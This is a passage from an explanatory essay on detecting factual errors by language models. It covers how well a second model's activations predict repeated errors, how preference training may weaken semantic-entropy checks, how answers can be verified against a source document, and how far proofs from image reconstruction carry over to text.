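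A second model helps because different models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Some of the benefit comes from using a larger model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, a classifier scored 0.825 with that model's own activations, 0.874 with those of Llama3.1-70B and 0.879 with both. But adding the activations of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 0.813 alone, also raised the score from 0.825 to 0.845.

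Preference training could make errors more repetitive. In the earlier example, when an answer's probability rises from 70% to 95%, the chance that all ten samples give it rises from 3% to about 63%. The answer is wrong just as often as before, but semantic entropy would miss many more of these errors. Tan and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training, so their results don't test this prediction.

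### Answers that agree with a source

Checking output against a supplied document can catch errors that repeated sampling misses. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must add unsupported facts to a summary, because a program that can verify the summary against the document can filter them out. They note that OpenAI reported a larger reduction for GPT-4 in these errors than in errors about the wider world.

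An answer can pass this check and still be false if the document is wrong. If the newspaper misprinted the year of the library's opening, the most faithful answer would repeat the mistake, much as a reconstruction reproduces errors from a misadjusted camera. An answer can also go beyond the document, as "14 October 1932" does. Whether it passes depends on whether the check only rejects contradictions or also requires support. The binary reward of Chen and colleagues penalised only contradictions, so it did not penalise claims that the retrieved passages neither supported nor contradicted. A designer can require support for every claim in a text but not for every detail in an image, because an image has to include some null-space content.

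The central step in Iagaru and colleagues' proof about transferred details also applies to text. Two true images that give the same measurement produce the same output. Likewise, if the article would read the same whether the library opened on 14 October or 2 November, a model with no other information is as likely to give a particular date in one case as in the other. Any exact date it gives is wrong in at least one case. This follows from logic alone, but it doesn't show how often real models make such errors.

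The numerical results are harder to carry over to language models. The bounds that Iagaru and colleagues derive require a distance between outputs, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two statements. The doubling of uncertainty that Cohen and colleagues prove concerns the entropy of the difference between the output and the truth. Sentences can't be subtracted from one another as pixels can, so for language models the result is only an analogy.
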